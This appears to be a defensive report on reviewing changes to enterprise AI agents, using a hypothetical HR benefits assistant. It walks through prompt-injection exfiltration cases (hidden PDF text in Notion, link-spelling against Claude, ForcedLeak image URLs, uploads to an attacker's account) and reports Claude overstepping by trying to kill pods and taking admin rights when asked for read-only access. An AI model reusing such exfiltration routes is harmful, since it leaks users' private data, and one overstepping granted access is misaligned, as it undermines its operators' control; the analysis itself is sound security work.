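Under the FDA's approach, a plan exempts only the changes it names, whereas a simple threshold exempts everything below a line, including edits nobody has thought of. The builder must also validate each change by an agreed method, so changes approved in advance are still checked. Writing the plan takes work, and some edits are hard to describe ahead of time. "Improve the wording" would be a poor entry, because neither the builder nor the reviewer could say which rewrites it covers.

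This approach is weakest on rewritten instructions. The sentence about disputes gives the benefits assistant no new data, tool or user, so a rule based on reach and power would not require approval for it. Supporters of the rule can reply that the damage stays within limits a reviewer has already accepted. That reply is strong for an agent that reads a few policy pages, but weak for one that already has enough access to do serious harm. A company could also mark certain sentences, such as those on pay, tax and disputes, and require approval for any edit to them.

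### Test behaviour and release gradually

Whether approval is required for every change or only some, it usually means that a person looks at a configuration and judges what the agent will do. There are reasons to doubt that anyone can do this well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that an agent may respond differently to what looks like the same prompt, because the model's output is partly random, the other text it receives varies, and the systems it works with keep changing. An agent may also use its tools in an unexpected order, turning a small mistake into a large one. The agencies conclude that this unpredictability makes it hard to fully assess security risks before deployment.

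If that is right, the best evidence about a change comes from running the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend trying agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes have no real consequences, and having testers attack them there. Because outputs vary, a tester learns little from asking the benefits assistant one question about part-time leave and getting a correct answer. Testers should collect several responses to the same prompt and see how the agent behaves with different tools, models and levels of access.

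Testing continues after release. The agencies recommend starting with limited access and autonomy and expanding both in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. They also suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more privileges.

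For the benefits assistant, a gradual release might go as follows:

1. The builder runs the same set of questions on the live and pending versions, several times each, including disputes over leave balances and requests for a colleague's salary.
2. The 20 HR staff use the pending version for two weeks, without the payroll folder or the email tool.
3. Fifty employees get access, and HR reads a sample of their conversations.
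4. The company opens the assistant to all 5,000 employees if the sample looks good, and returns to the previous version if it doesn't.

Software teams already work in a similar way. GitLab's *AI Section Product Development Flow* describes how the company's AI engineers release work in small pieces that are easy to undo. They put new features behind feature flags, which turn a feature on only for chosen users, so the team can use the features while building them. A product manager still has to confirm that the work is good enough, and a designer has to sign off, before customers get it.

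There may also be a theoretical reason not to rely on one check before release. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents it as support for a security model in which organisations monitor and update AI systems continuously. This fits the case for watching an agent after release, although a reviewer can't use such a general result to determine whether a particular edit is safe.

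The main weakness of testing is that it can easily miss rare problems. Suppose the new sentence about disputes leads the assistant to give harmful advice in 1 conversation out of 200, and a pilot covers 100 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that the problem never appears is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. The pilot would need around 600 conversations to have a 95% chance of encountering the problem at least once, which would take six weeks if 20 HR staff each asked one question per working day. Somebody would also have to recognise the bad advice when it appeared.

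The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation, so good results may not carry over to ordinary use. An assistant with access to the whole payroll folder can also pass every test if nobody on the test team thinks to ask for a colleague's salary. In that case, the reviewer would learn more by glancing at the list of data sources than from the test results.

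Gradual release puts the risk on the first group of users. That seems acceptable when an agent gives a wrong answer about leave, because HR can correct it. It is harder to justify when an agent emails salary details to the wrong person, because a rollback won't retrieve the email. People who favour gradual release can answer that every method lets some faults through, and that it is better for a fault to affect fifty employees than 5,000. The agencies also advise keeping early access narrow, which makes the worst faults less likely in the first phase.

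### Control the action when it happens

Someone who approves an action can see what the agent is about to do, such as the text of an email and the address it will go to, whereas someone who approves a version has to imagine what the agent might do. The person approving the action can judge it without knowing whether a bad edit, an injected instruction or a new model caused it. On this view, a company can let builders change their agents fairly freely, as long as consequential actions have to pass a check when they happen.

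The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a security argument for checking permissions at each request. Some systems decide what an agent may do only once, at startup. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds another vendor's scheduling component without examining its privileges closely, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the component. Because the system still relies on its startup decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

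Approving a version is the same type of decision. The reviewer approves it once, and the approval stays in force for weeks while the agent's inputs and surroundings change. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions against central rules each time the agent acts, with stricter checks for more important actions. Moderately important actions would need agreement from several agents, and the most important would need a person's approval as well as agreement among the agents.

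OpenAI's workspace agents rely heavily on this type of control. According to OpenAI, anyone with "Can edit" access can change an agent's shared draft and publish a new version. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a second person approving it. When the agent runs, its write actions in connected apps are set to "Always ask" by default. If an editor added the email tool to the benefits assistant and published it the same afternoon, the assistant would still have to ask before sending anything.

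The OpenAI security overview describes two levels of control over actions. Administrators decide which apps and actions are available in the workspace, and they can limit the parameters agents may use, for example by allowing email only to certain addresses. Builders can then set approval rules and further constraints for their own agents. If a builder changes "Always ask" to "Never ask", the administrator's workspace-wide limits still give some protection.

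OpenAI also makes changes easy to reverse, because editors can preview an agent's earlier versions and republish one. Together with approval of write actions, this is a coherent alternative to reviewing versions. A person can stop a harmful action if it comes up, and the team can then return to the version that worked. Administrators get a trace of every run, which they can use to look for the cause.

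OpenAI combines action controls with some rules that resemble a threshold on reach or power. Administrators decide who may publish agents to the workspace directory and who may publish agents that use shared connections. Editors can invite teammates to chat with an agent, but only its owner can open it to the whole workspace, let others edit it, or set up its channels. While an agent is active in Slack, only the owner can add or update its apps.

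This approach misses many harms because they involve no write action. If the benefits assistant tells an employee what a colleague earns, it has only read a file and answered a question, so the default approval would not apply. Nor would it apply if the assistant gave bad advice in a dispute. Checking each data request against the access rights of the person asking would prevent some disclosures, but no permission check can detect a misleading explanation of the leave policy.

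Another difficulty is that OpenAI places the approval request during the agent's run, so the decision will often fall to the person using the agent, who may know less about the risks than an administrator would. The user may also be the one causing the harm, like the insider who asked a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs. If the agent runs overnight, there may be nobody to ask. The easiest way to keep such an agent working is to choose "Never ask", which removes the approval step when nobody is watching the agent.

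Action controls can't entirely replace the review of changes, because the approval settings and constraints are themselves part of the configuration, and somebody has to notice when a builder loosens them. A company that relies on these controls could allow most edits without review but require a second person to approve any change from "Always ask" to "Never ask", or the removal of a constraint. OpenAI advises care with approval settings wherever an agent can send, edit, post or delete content.

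### Where the views disagree

The pending version of the benefits assistant contains four edits, and the views would treat them quite differently:

| Edit | Approve every version | Approve wider reach or power | Test and release gradually | Control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence about disputes | Waits for approval | Goes live | Goes to a small group after tests with sample disputes | Goes live |
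| Payroll folder | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Goes to a small group after tests that ask for colleagues' salaries | Goes live, perhaps with a check on each request for a file |
| Email tool | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Goes to a small group after tests in a sandbox | Goes live, but each email waits for consent |
| Audience of 5,000 | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Grows in stages | Goes live |

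A company could combine the columns, for example by requiring approval for the payroll folder, testing the new sentence and holding each email for consent. Which combination makes sense depends on six questions of fact:

- How much do permissions reveal about risk? If a list of data sources and tools shows most of the harm an agent could do, it is efficient to review only changes to that list. If much of the harm comes from new combinations, or from new uses of old access, such a review will miss it.
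- Does a larger audience matter by itself? Glean's thresholds treat it as a reason for approval. It might instead matter mainly when people gain access they did not have before, as they can through shared connections in Slack.
- How well can a reader predict what changed instructions will do? Approving every version is worth the delay only if reviewers can spot a harmful sentence when they see one.
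- What do tests catch that readers miss? Test sets and pilots both have gaps, and Anthropic's postmortem of April 2026 is part of the evidence on how large those gaps can be.
- How carefully do approvers look? This affects people who approve versions as much as people who approve single actions, and either group may start clicking through requests out of habit.
- What changes without any review? When Glean moved customers' agents to different models in August, it created no new version, so even a company that approved every version would have had nothing to approve.

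## How a new data source or a write-capable tool changes the risk

The pending version of the benefits assistant adds access to a payroll folder and a tool for sending email. Together, these would let the assistant email salary records to anyone, which neither would allow alone. A reviewer who considered them separately might approve both, because HR staff handle confidential records every day and almost every office program can send email.

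If much of the danger comes from combinations like this one, a reviewer has to consider all the permissions the agent would have after a change, not just the added ones. The pending version's larger audience raises separate problems, so suppose for now that only the 20 HR staff use the assistant.

### What a data source adds

The most obvious risk is exposing confidential material, and a folder may hold more of it than its name suggests. Payroll files can contain bank details and court-ordered deductions as well as salaries, and hardly any questions about benefits require these files.

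A new source can also bring in text written by outsiders, which makes prompt injection possible. The danger depends on the kind of source. *LivePI* (2026) is a benchmark that plants attacks in the different places an agent reads. Instructions planted in a group chat worked against every model, while those in emails worked only 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. The weakness in group chats may lie partly in how the tested agent handled messages, so other products might do better. But a permission list would show a group chat and a mailbox the same way, as one new data source each.

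Outdated or wrong material can do harm even without an attacker. Suppose the builder adds a folder of old policies so the assistant can answer questions about past years. The assistant might then quote the 2023 limit on parental leave to someone planning leave for 2027. Nothing in the folder is confidential and only HR can write to it, so a reviewer who checked only for confidential data and possible attacks would approve it.

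A single source can have all of these problems. The ticket inbox contains employees' medical details, text that any employee can write, and answers HR gave under last year's rules.

### What a write-capable tool adds

Agents increasingly use tools that change things. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

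Some of the changes are irreversible, and they vary greatly in how much they matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about its agent for programmers, describes a scale for rating harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A reviewer could rate each action of a new tool the same way. For the benefits assistant, saving a draft email would score close to 0, and sending an employee's bank details to a stranger would score much higher.

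Anthropic also reports that Claude nearly carried out a destructive write on the company's own systems. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The commands were stopped by auto mode, an automated check that examines each action before it runs. Anthropic mentions no attacker, so this seems to have been the agent's own mistake.

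Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, but auto mode stopped it. Tools that can edit permissions need particular care, because an agent could use them to widen access without anyone submitting a new version.

Errors can also spread to other systems. If the benefits assistant could edit leave records and entered a wrong balance, the payroll system might use it to calculate someone's pay, and a manager might use it to plan a project. The assistant might also read the wrong balance the next day and repeat it to HR as fact.

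### Why a read-only tool can still send data out

Data can leave the company through a tool that only reads, just as it can through an email tool. To read something, the tool has to send a request, and the request contains information. A web search sends the search terms to somebody's server, and opening a page sends the page's address. An attacker who owns the server can read whatever the agent put in the request.

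*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Abi Raghuram demonstrated this in September 2025 with Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for Notion's agent to read a list of clients and put their names and revenue into a web address. Notion's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so when the agent entered the address, it sent the client data to the server at that address.

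Anthropic had tried to prevent this kind of leak in the tool Claude uses to open web pages. The tool could open addresses the user had entered or a web search had returned, but not addresses Claude had made up. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around the restriction. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a website with a page for each letter of the alphabet, each linking to pages for the next letter. He added a notice telling Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name through the links. Each page Claude opened gave the server one more letter, and Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

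The requests an agent sends to a tool can reveal information even without an attacker. ChatGPT lets administrators restrict many apps to read actions, but OpenAI's help page on controls for plugins and apps, *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, says that queries and prompts go to the connected app, whose own data policies then apply. All of the benefits assistant's searches currently stay on the company's systems. If the company moved its policy pages to an outside vendor's MCP server, a search for "leave for cancer treatment", perhaps with an employee's name attached, would go to that vendor. For any read-only tool, the reviewer should ask who runs the server that receives its requests.

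### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", proposed a simple test for dangerous combinations in June 2025. According to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

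An attacker writes an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent then fetches private data and sends it to the attacker through an outside connection. Willison includes image loading and links that a user might click among the ways data can leave.

Salesforce's agent, Agentforce, had all three in 2025. Salesforce customers can put a form on their website for people who want a sales call. Sasi Levi and Noma Security showed that an outsider could hide instructions in such a form, in an attack called ForcedLeak. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it collected the email addresses of other sales contacts and wrote them into the URL of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the email addresses to the server hosting it.

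Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired and the researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected its list and restricted the links its agent can generate. The researchers staged this leak, so it shows that the route worked, but not that criminals used it. A reviewer would have had trouble finding the route in a list of tools, because the agent sent the data by displaying an image.

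Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by not giving an agent private data, outside content and a way to send data out all at once. He distrusts products that filter out malicious instructions, because an attacker can keep trying even if the filter catches 95% of attacks. He usually recommends removing the agent's ability to send data out, since agents are much less useful without private data or outside content.

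In September 2025, *The Economist* argued that AI engineers should expect unreliable behaviour and build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison replied that this does not work for security, because an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that get through. His reply is convincing about deliberate attacks, which, unlike flaws in iron, are aimed at a system's weakest point. Redundancy makes more sense against an agent's own mistakes, such as the deletions at Anthropic, because nobody is trying to get those past the defences.

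### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similar rule for the Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

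Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that someone could trick into forwarding a private inbox. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders (keeping B and C), run in a test environment with no sensitive data (keeping A and C), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (keeping A and B).

The two ideas overlap, but a reviewer could reach different conclusions with them:

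| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Theft of private data | Theft of data and harmful actions |
| What counts as an exit | Any way to send data out | Any way to send data out or change something |
| What it applies to | The agent's combined tools | One session |
| If all three are present | Remove one | Remove one, start a new session, or have a person or another reliable check supervise the agent |

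The session limit gives builders more freedom. For example, an agent could research a subject on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A reviewer should check the agent's memory before relying on this, because a malicious instruction saved in one session could return in the next.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the overlap between untrustworthy input and the ability to change things as "safe". An attacker could still do harm through an agent that has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that matter little to its user's security, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta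 also changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply successfully defends the rule, but the reviewer still has to decide which systems are sensitive. A reviewer may not realise that a leave calendar is sensitive until an agent deletes everyone's booked holidays.

The live benefits assistant has A, because any employee can write to the ticket inbox, and B, because it reads employees' private information. Adding the payroll folder leaves it with A and B, so a reviewer who used only the Rule of Two would approve the folder, even though it lets the assistant read everyone's salary. The same reviewer would stop the email tool, because it adds C and the rule then requires supervision or the removal of A or B. Meta itself says that the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges, an agent's mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

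### Counting routes

A reviewer can get a finer measure by counting routes. A route is one data source paired with one exit, and an exit is any way for information to leave the agent. The live version of the benefits assistant has three sources (the policy pages, the leave calendar and the ticket inbox) and one exit, its reply to the person asking, so it has three routes.

| Version | Sources | Exits | Routes |
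|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| With the payroll folder only | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| With the email tool only | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| With both | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Adding payroll alone creates one new route, and adding email alone creates three. The pending version adds both and creates five. Adding up the separate counts misses the route from payroll to email, which exists only when the assistant has both.

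An agent with *s* sources and *e* exits has *s* × *e* routes, so a new source adds *e* routes and a new exit adds *s*. If an agent reads 30 sources and has two exits, one more source adds two routes, but one more exit adds 30. A single new exit can therefore matter more the longer a company has been connecting data to the agent.

Separately approved changes can also add up. Suppose the builder submits the payroll folder in March and the email tool in June. The March reviewer sees that the assistant can only reply to HR staff and approves the folder. In June, another reviewer sees one new tool for sending leave summaries to employees and approves it. Both decisions look reasonable from the list of changes, but the June change adds four routes, including the one from payroll to email. To notice these routes, the June reviewer would need to see the sources the assistant already had.

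Public tools show the same pattern. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for the three abilities that together make up the lethal trifecta, which are bringing in outside content, reading private data and sending data over a network. It confirmed at least one of these in 1,062 tools, of which 1,043 had only one ability and two had all three.

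A company that assessed each tool separately would therefore find a complete trifecta in only two of the 12,230. But the tools Zhao and colleagues identified can form about 37.6 million combinations with one tool for each ability. Nobody would install most of these combinations, and many might not work. Still, when the researchers built and attacked ten combinations, they stole data through nine.

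The route count doesn't account for sensitivity, so a policy page quoted to an HR adviser counts the same as a salary emailed to a stranger. It also leaves out how likely the agent is to send information along a route, and controls such as a limit on recipients. It treats all sources alike, whether HR or an attacker wrote them, and it stops at the first exit, although a file that one agent writes may become a source for another. It is best used as a list of pairs for the reviewer to consider rather than as a score.

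Software can draw up such a list. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents SCAN-MCP, which maps possible data flows between tools and discards those that don't fit technically. Its developers ran it on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. But it maps the tools of one server at a time, so a company that connects payroll through one server and email through another would still have to check that pair itself.

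### How often information takes a route

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that some routes are much more likely to leak than others, even with no attacker. The researchers gave agents office and programming tasks that involved tools from eight MCP servers, including tools for files, databases and web browsing. The data included fake passwords and access keys, and the researchers counted a leak if one of these strings appeared in something the agent later wrote elsewhere. They ran 147 tasks in several versions with five models, 3,615 runs in total.

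Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, so it had to copy the secrets too. Other tasks asked for something like a summary or a report, so the agent could have left the secrets out. It still copied secrets in 11.5% of those runs with the best model, GPT-5.2, and in 41.3% with the worst, MiniMax-M2.7.

The route made a large difference. With GPT-5.4, secrets spread in 29 of 39 runs where the agent moved information from a web page to a file or database, but in none of the 39 runs where the secrets were only near the material it was working on. These figures include tasks that required copying. Li and colleagues suggest that a web page is riskier because it has no columns to choose from, so the agent tends to take all of its text. In their statistical comparison, the type of route explained about twice as much of the variation as the choice of model.

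Each tool in the experiment was harmless by itself, and the agents needed both read and write access to do their jobs. Li and colleagues conclude that permissions on individual tools cannot prevent this kind of leak. Their tasks were artificial and did not include email or cloud storage, so the percentages may be quite different in a real company. They also counted only exact copies, so they would have missed any confidential information that an agent paraphrased.

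The experiment also shows that the risk can change a great deal while the permissions stay the same. Detailed instructions on what to leave out, with examples, reduced avoidable leaks from 13.9% to 0.3% for GPT-5.4. A short privacy reminder helped much less. If a builder later deleted the detailed instructions to shorten the text, the leaks could return, but a list of permissions would show no change. The instructions helped less with weaker models. MiniMax-M2.7 still leaked in 26.9% of runs, down from 50.9%, counting the tasks that required copying.

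### How often prompt injection succeeds

Attackers cause leaks beyond those an agent makes by accident. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, which AI companies and two government institutes helped to organise. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved agents with tools for areas such as shopping, health care and finance, and the rest involved coding or operating a computer.

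In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one thing the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The participant usually tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action and then give the user an answer that hid it. In one scenario, the participant used a marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The lethal trifecta would not cover that attack because no data leaves the company, but the Rule of Two would.

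Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

These rates probably overstate how often a single real attack would succeed. The participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But a real attacker can also try repeatedly, and at a 0.5% success rate, about 140 independent attempts would give an even chance of succeeding at least once.

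Newer models are still vulnerable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Attacks also reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's score for useful work from 75.0% to 52.6%. An agent that reads hostile material can therefore harm a company even if it has no write-capable tools.

The best recent result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In 72 scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. The attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the test used the software versions available in mid-July 2026. In late August, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that Johann Rehberger, a prompt injection specialist, had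 found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time by his count.

Willison describes an October 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got through most of them more than 90% of the time. A low reported attack success rate should therefore reassure a reviewer somewhat, but it doesn't justify connecting every data source and tool to the agent.

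### What scopes, limits and approvals change

Narrowing the assistant's access reduces what can pass through each route. If HR staff mainly ask about pension contributions, the company could give the assistant one file of contributions instead of the whole payroll folder. The number of routes would stay the same, but a leak would reveal much less. The company could also limit the assistant to tickets that an HR adviser has already read, which would make it harder for an employee to plant an instruction in one.

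Limits on a tool's parameters leave fewer ways for data to get out, but they can miss some. For example, an email tool that can write only to the person asking can still leak data. In May, Willison described a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. An attacker could make the agent put an external image in the message. When the user opened it, the mail program requested the image from the attacker's server, and the image's address could contain links for downloading the user's files. A limit on recipients should therefore come with a rule against external images.

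Limits on domains can fail too, even when the domains are trustworthy. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own, where anyone could open an account. Researchers at Prompt Armor got the agent to upload files to Anthropic's domain with an attacker's access key, which put the files in the attacker's account.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits outgoing network requests more broadly. Willison likes it because ordinary software enforces the limits, so an attacker's instructions can't override them. OpenAI says that injected instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

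Requiring approval for write actions can still let data leave an agent without review. By default, an OpenAI workspace agent would ask for a person's consent before sending an email with salary data, but not before running a web search containing the same data, because a search does not count as a write. ChatGPT's general app settings, which do not govern workspace agents, include a better criterion. Their "Important actions" option requires consent if an action might reveal sensitive information, be hard to reverse or have a significant effect outside ChatGPT.

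Approvals also depend on the person paying attention. In a test by Anthropic, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode would have stopped 89% of the same commands.

Software can also track the data itself. Li and colleagues tested a guard that recognises sensitive values an agent has read and blocks attempts to write them elsewhere. In 39 pairs of runs on the web-page route, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaked data in 79.5% of runs without the guard and 51.3% with it, and completed about as many tasks either way.

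### What this means for the four views

The evidence partly supports requiring approval only for changes that widen an agent's reach or power. Builders usually complete a dangerous combination by adding something, so a list of additions is a good way to decide when to hold a review. The list has to include read-only tools and loosened limits, since both can create a way for data to leave. The reviewer still needs to see the agent's full configuration.

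The rule is less effective when the permissions stay the same. The effect of detailed instructions on GPT-5.4 suggests that instructions about confidential data can work as a safeguard, so a company should require approval before a builder removes them. This also supports approving every version, provided each reviewer sees more than the latest edit.

Companies that prefer testing can borrow Li and colleagues' method. The builder could put an invented employee with a distinctive salary in a copy of the payroll folder, run ordinary tasks, and search every reply, email and outgoing request for that salary. This would catch accidental leaks that a pilot user might never notice. It would not show how the assistant behaves under attack, because the 20 HR staff have no reason to attack it. To test that, the company would need people to plant instructions in test tickets.

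Controls on actions work best when the harm happens at one visible moment, such as when the agent sends an email. They should cover every way data can leave, including through searches and images.

A direct experiment could show how much combinations matter. Li and colleagues varied the tasks but did not add tools one at a time. A company or a researcher could run four versions of the same agent, like those in the table of routes, with identical tasks and attacks, and measure the harm in each. The harm caused by the combination itself would be:

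harm with both − harm with payroll only − harm with email only + harm in the live version

For the number of routes, this gives 8 − 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. If the same calculation with measured harm gave a result close to zero across many agents, reviewers could safely judge additions one at a time. If the result were large and positive, they would have to judge the whole configuration. The measure of harm would need to give more weight to a leaked salary than to a leaked policy page, and the tasks should come from real work.

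## How a wider audience changes the risk

The builder of the benefits assistant could drop the payroll folder, the email tool and the new sentence about disputes, and submit a version that changes only the audience, from 20 HR staff to 5,000 employees. The assistant would have the same tools and data as the live version, but a warehouse worker could now ask it why a colleague is on sick leave, and it might find the answer in the ticket inbox.

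The worker couldn't have opened that inbox directly. A wider audience also sends more requests, including some nobody planned for, and contains more people who might attack the assistant or act on a wrong answer. Choosing the right account can solve the access problem, but it does much less about errors and attacks.

### Whose access the agent uses

An agent that works through each user's own account can fetch only what that user could already open. According to Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams*, agents built on a SharePoint site answer with the permissions of the person asking, and sharing an agent doesn't change the permissions on its sources.

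A shared connection can turn the agent into a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, was allowed to write in its own directory so that it could save statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

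Hardy says the fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not keep them apart. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. An agent can develop the same fault without any new permission if its builder adds users who have less access than the agent.

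*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition that a reviewer can apply. Let R be the set of all permitted pairs of an account and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) is not in R, but (agent, resource) is in R.

For each group of new users, the reviewer can therefore list what the agent's account can open and cross out what those users can open themselves. This leaves nothing for the 20 HR staff, but it leaves the ticket inbox and the leave calendar for the warehouse worker.

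An instruction such as "discuss only the employee's own records" would help but wouldn't be a dependable limit. Models generally don't learn in training to question a user's authority, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses agents that take requests from other agents. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) adds that a model may use its authority differently when given the same input twice, and concludes that a security argument can't assume the model will choose correctly.

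The system that holds the data may not catch the mistake either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a payment request, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and makes the payment, because it has no way to detect that the user never agreed to it.

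Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, which both identifies the file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to supply the capability for the output file, so a user who didn't have one for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write output there. The benefits assistant could work similarly, reading the policy pages through its own account and the leave calendar through the employee's.

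### Why wide audiences often come with shared connections

Making an agent available to more people may also require changing its credentials. OpenAI requires every app connection to be shared before an agent can work in Slack, where users can't sign in during a run. A builder who adds a Slack channel to an agent that uses personal sign-ins must therefore switch those connections to shared ones.

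The new audience may also be larger than the builder expects. In large organisations with several linked Slack workspaces, people who have connected Slack can call any agent added to one of their workspaces, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*. OpenAI advises builders who use their own account for the connection to choose a trusted channel with only company employees.

In a shared conversation, information can also reach people who did not ask for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe a related product that staff use by mentioning @ChatGPT in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Its access depends on the permissions of the connected accounts, and everyone in the conversation can see its replies. If a manager who is entitled to information about an employee's leave asks for it in a channel, the reply may be visible to others who are not entitled to it.

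Convenience also leads builders to let an agent's users share one identity. Duffy (2026), posting in a Microsoft forum, wanted teammates to use an agent to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. The teammates had no ServiceNow accounts, so the agent kept asking them for a connection they didn't have. Duffy had read-only access, considered that sufficient, and eventually found the setting that made the tool use it. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* discusses the same complaint, that an agent works for its builder but not for others. Two of its three suggested remedies use a shared identity, and the third has each user sign in.

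The benefits assistant shows how much the account matters:

| | Narrow audience: 20 HR staff | Wide audience: 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| **User's own account** | Nobody gains access. Few people see a wrong answer, and most of them know the subject. | Nobody gains access, but there are more errors, more unexpected requests and more possible attackers. |
| **Shared connection** | Nobody gains access as long as all 20 can already open the data. | Most employees gain indirect access to tickets and leave records, in addition to the problems above. |

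The table applies only if the permissions on the underlying files are right. If someone has mistakenly opened an HR folder to the whole company, an agent that uses each person's own account will still search it on their behalf, and will probably find things nobody would have come across by browsing.

Microsoft has planned a control for the bottom-right corner, a Copilot Studio feature that prevents builders from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as the builder's own credentials. Microsoft (2026) listed the feature in July, with general release planned for September. According to a notice reproduced by itelio, the public preview date is July 24, and the checks apply when a builder designs, publishes or shares an agent. This control is more precise than a limit on audience alone because it depends on both the credentials and the sharing.

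### How many errors a larger audience produces

Even if nobody gains access to anything, more use means more errors. Assume that each person runs the assistant five times a day, and that one run in 10,000 ends in a harmful error, such as an employee giving up leave they were entitled to. The expected number of harmful errors per day is

users × runs per user × error rate.

| | 20 users | 5,000 users |
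|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 100 | 25,000 |
| Expected harmful errors | 0.01 a day, or one in about 100 days | 2.5 a day |
| Expected harmful errors in 20 working days | 0.2 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one in 20 working days | 18% | Almost 100% |

The last row also assumes that errors are independent. On these figures, HR would probably see no harmful errors in a month of use and could reasonably tell the reviewer that the assistant works well. If the whole company then started using it, the assistant would cause about 50 harmful errors in the first month.

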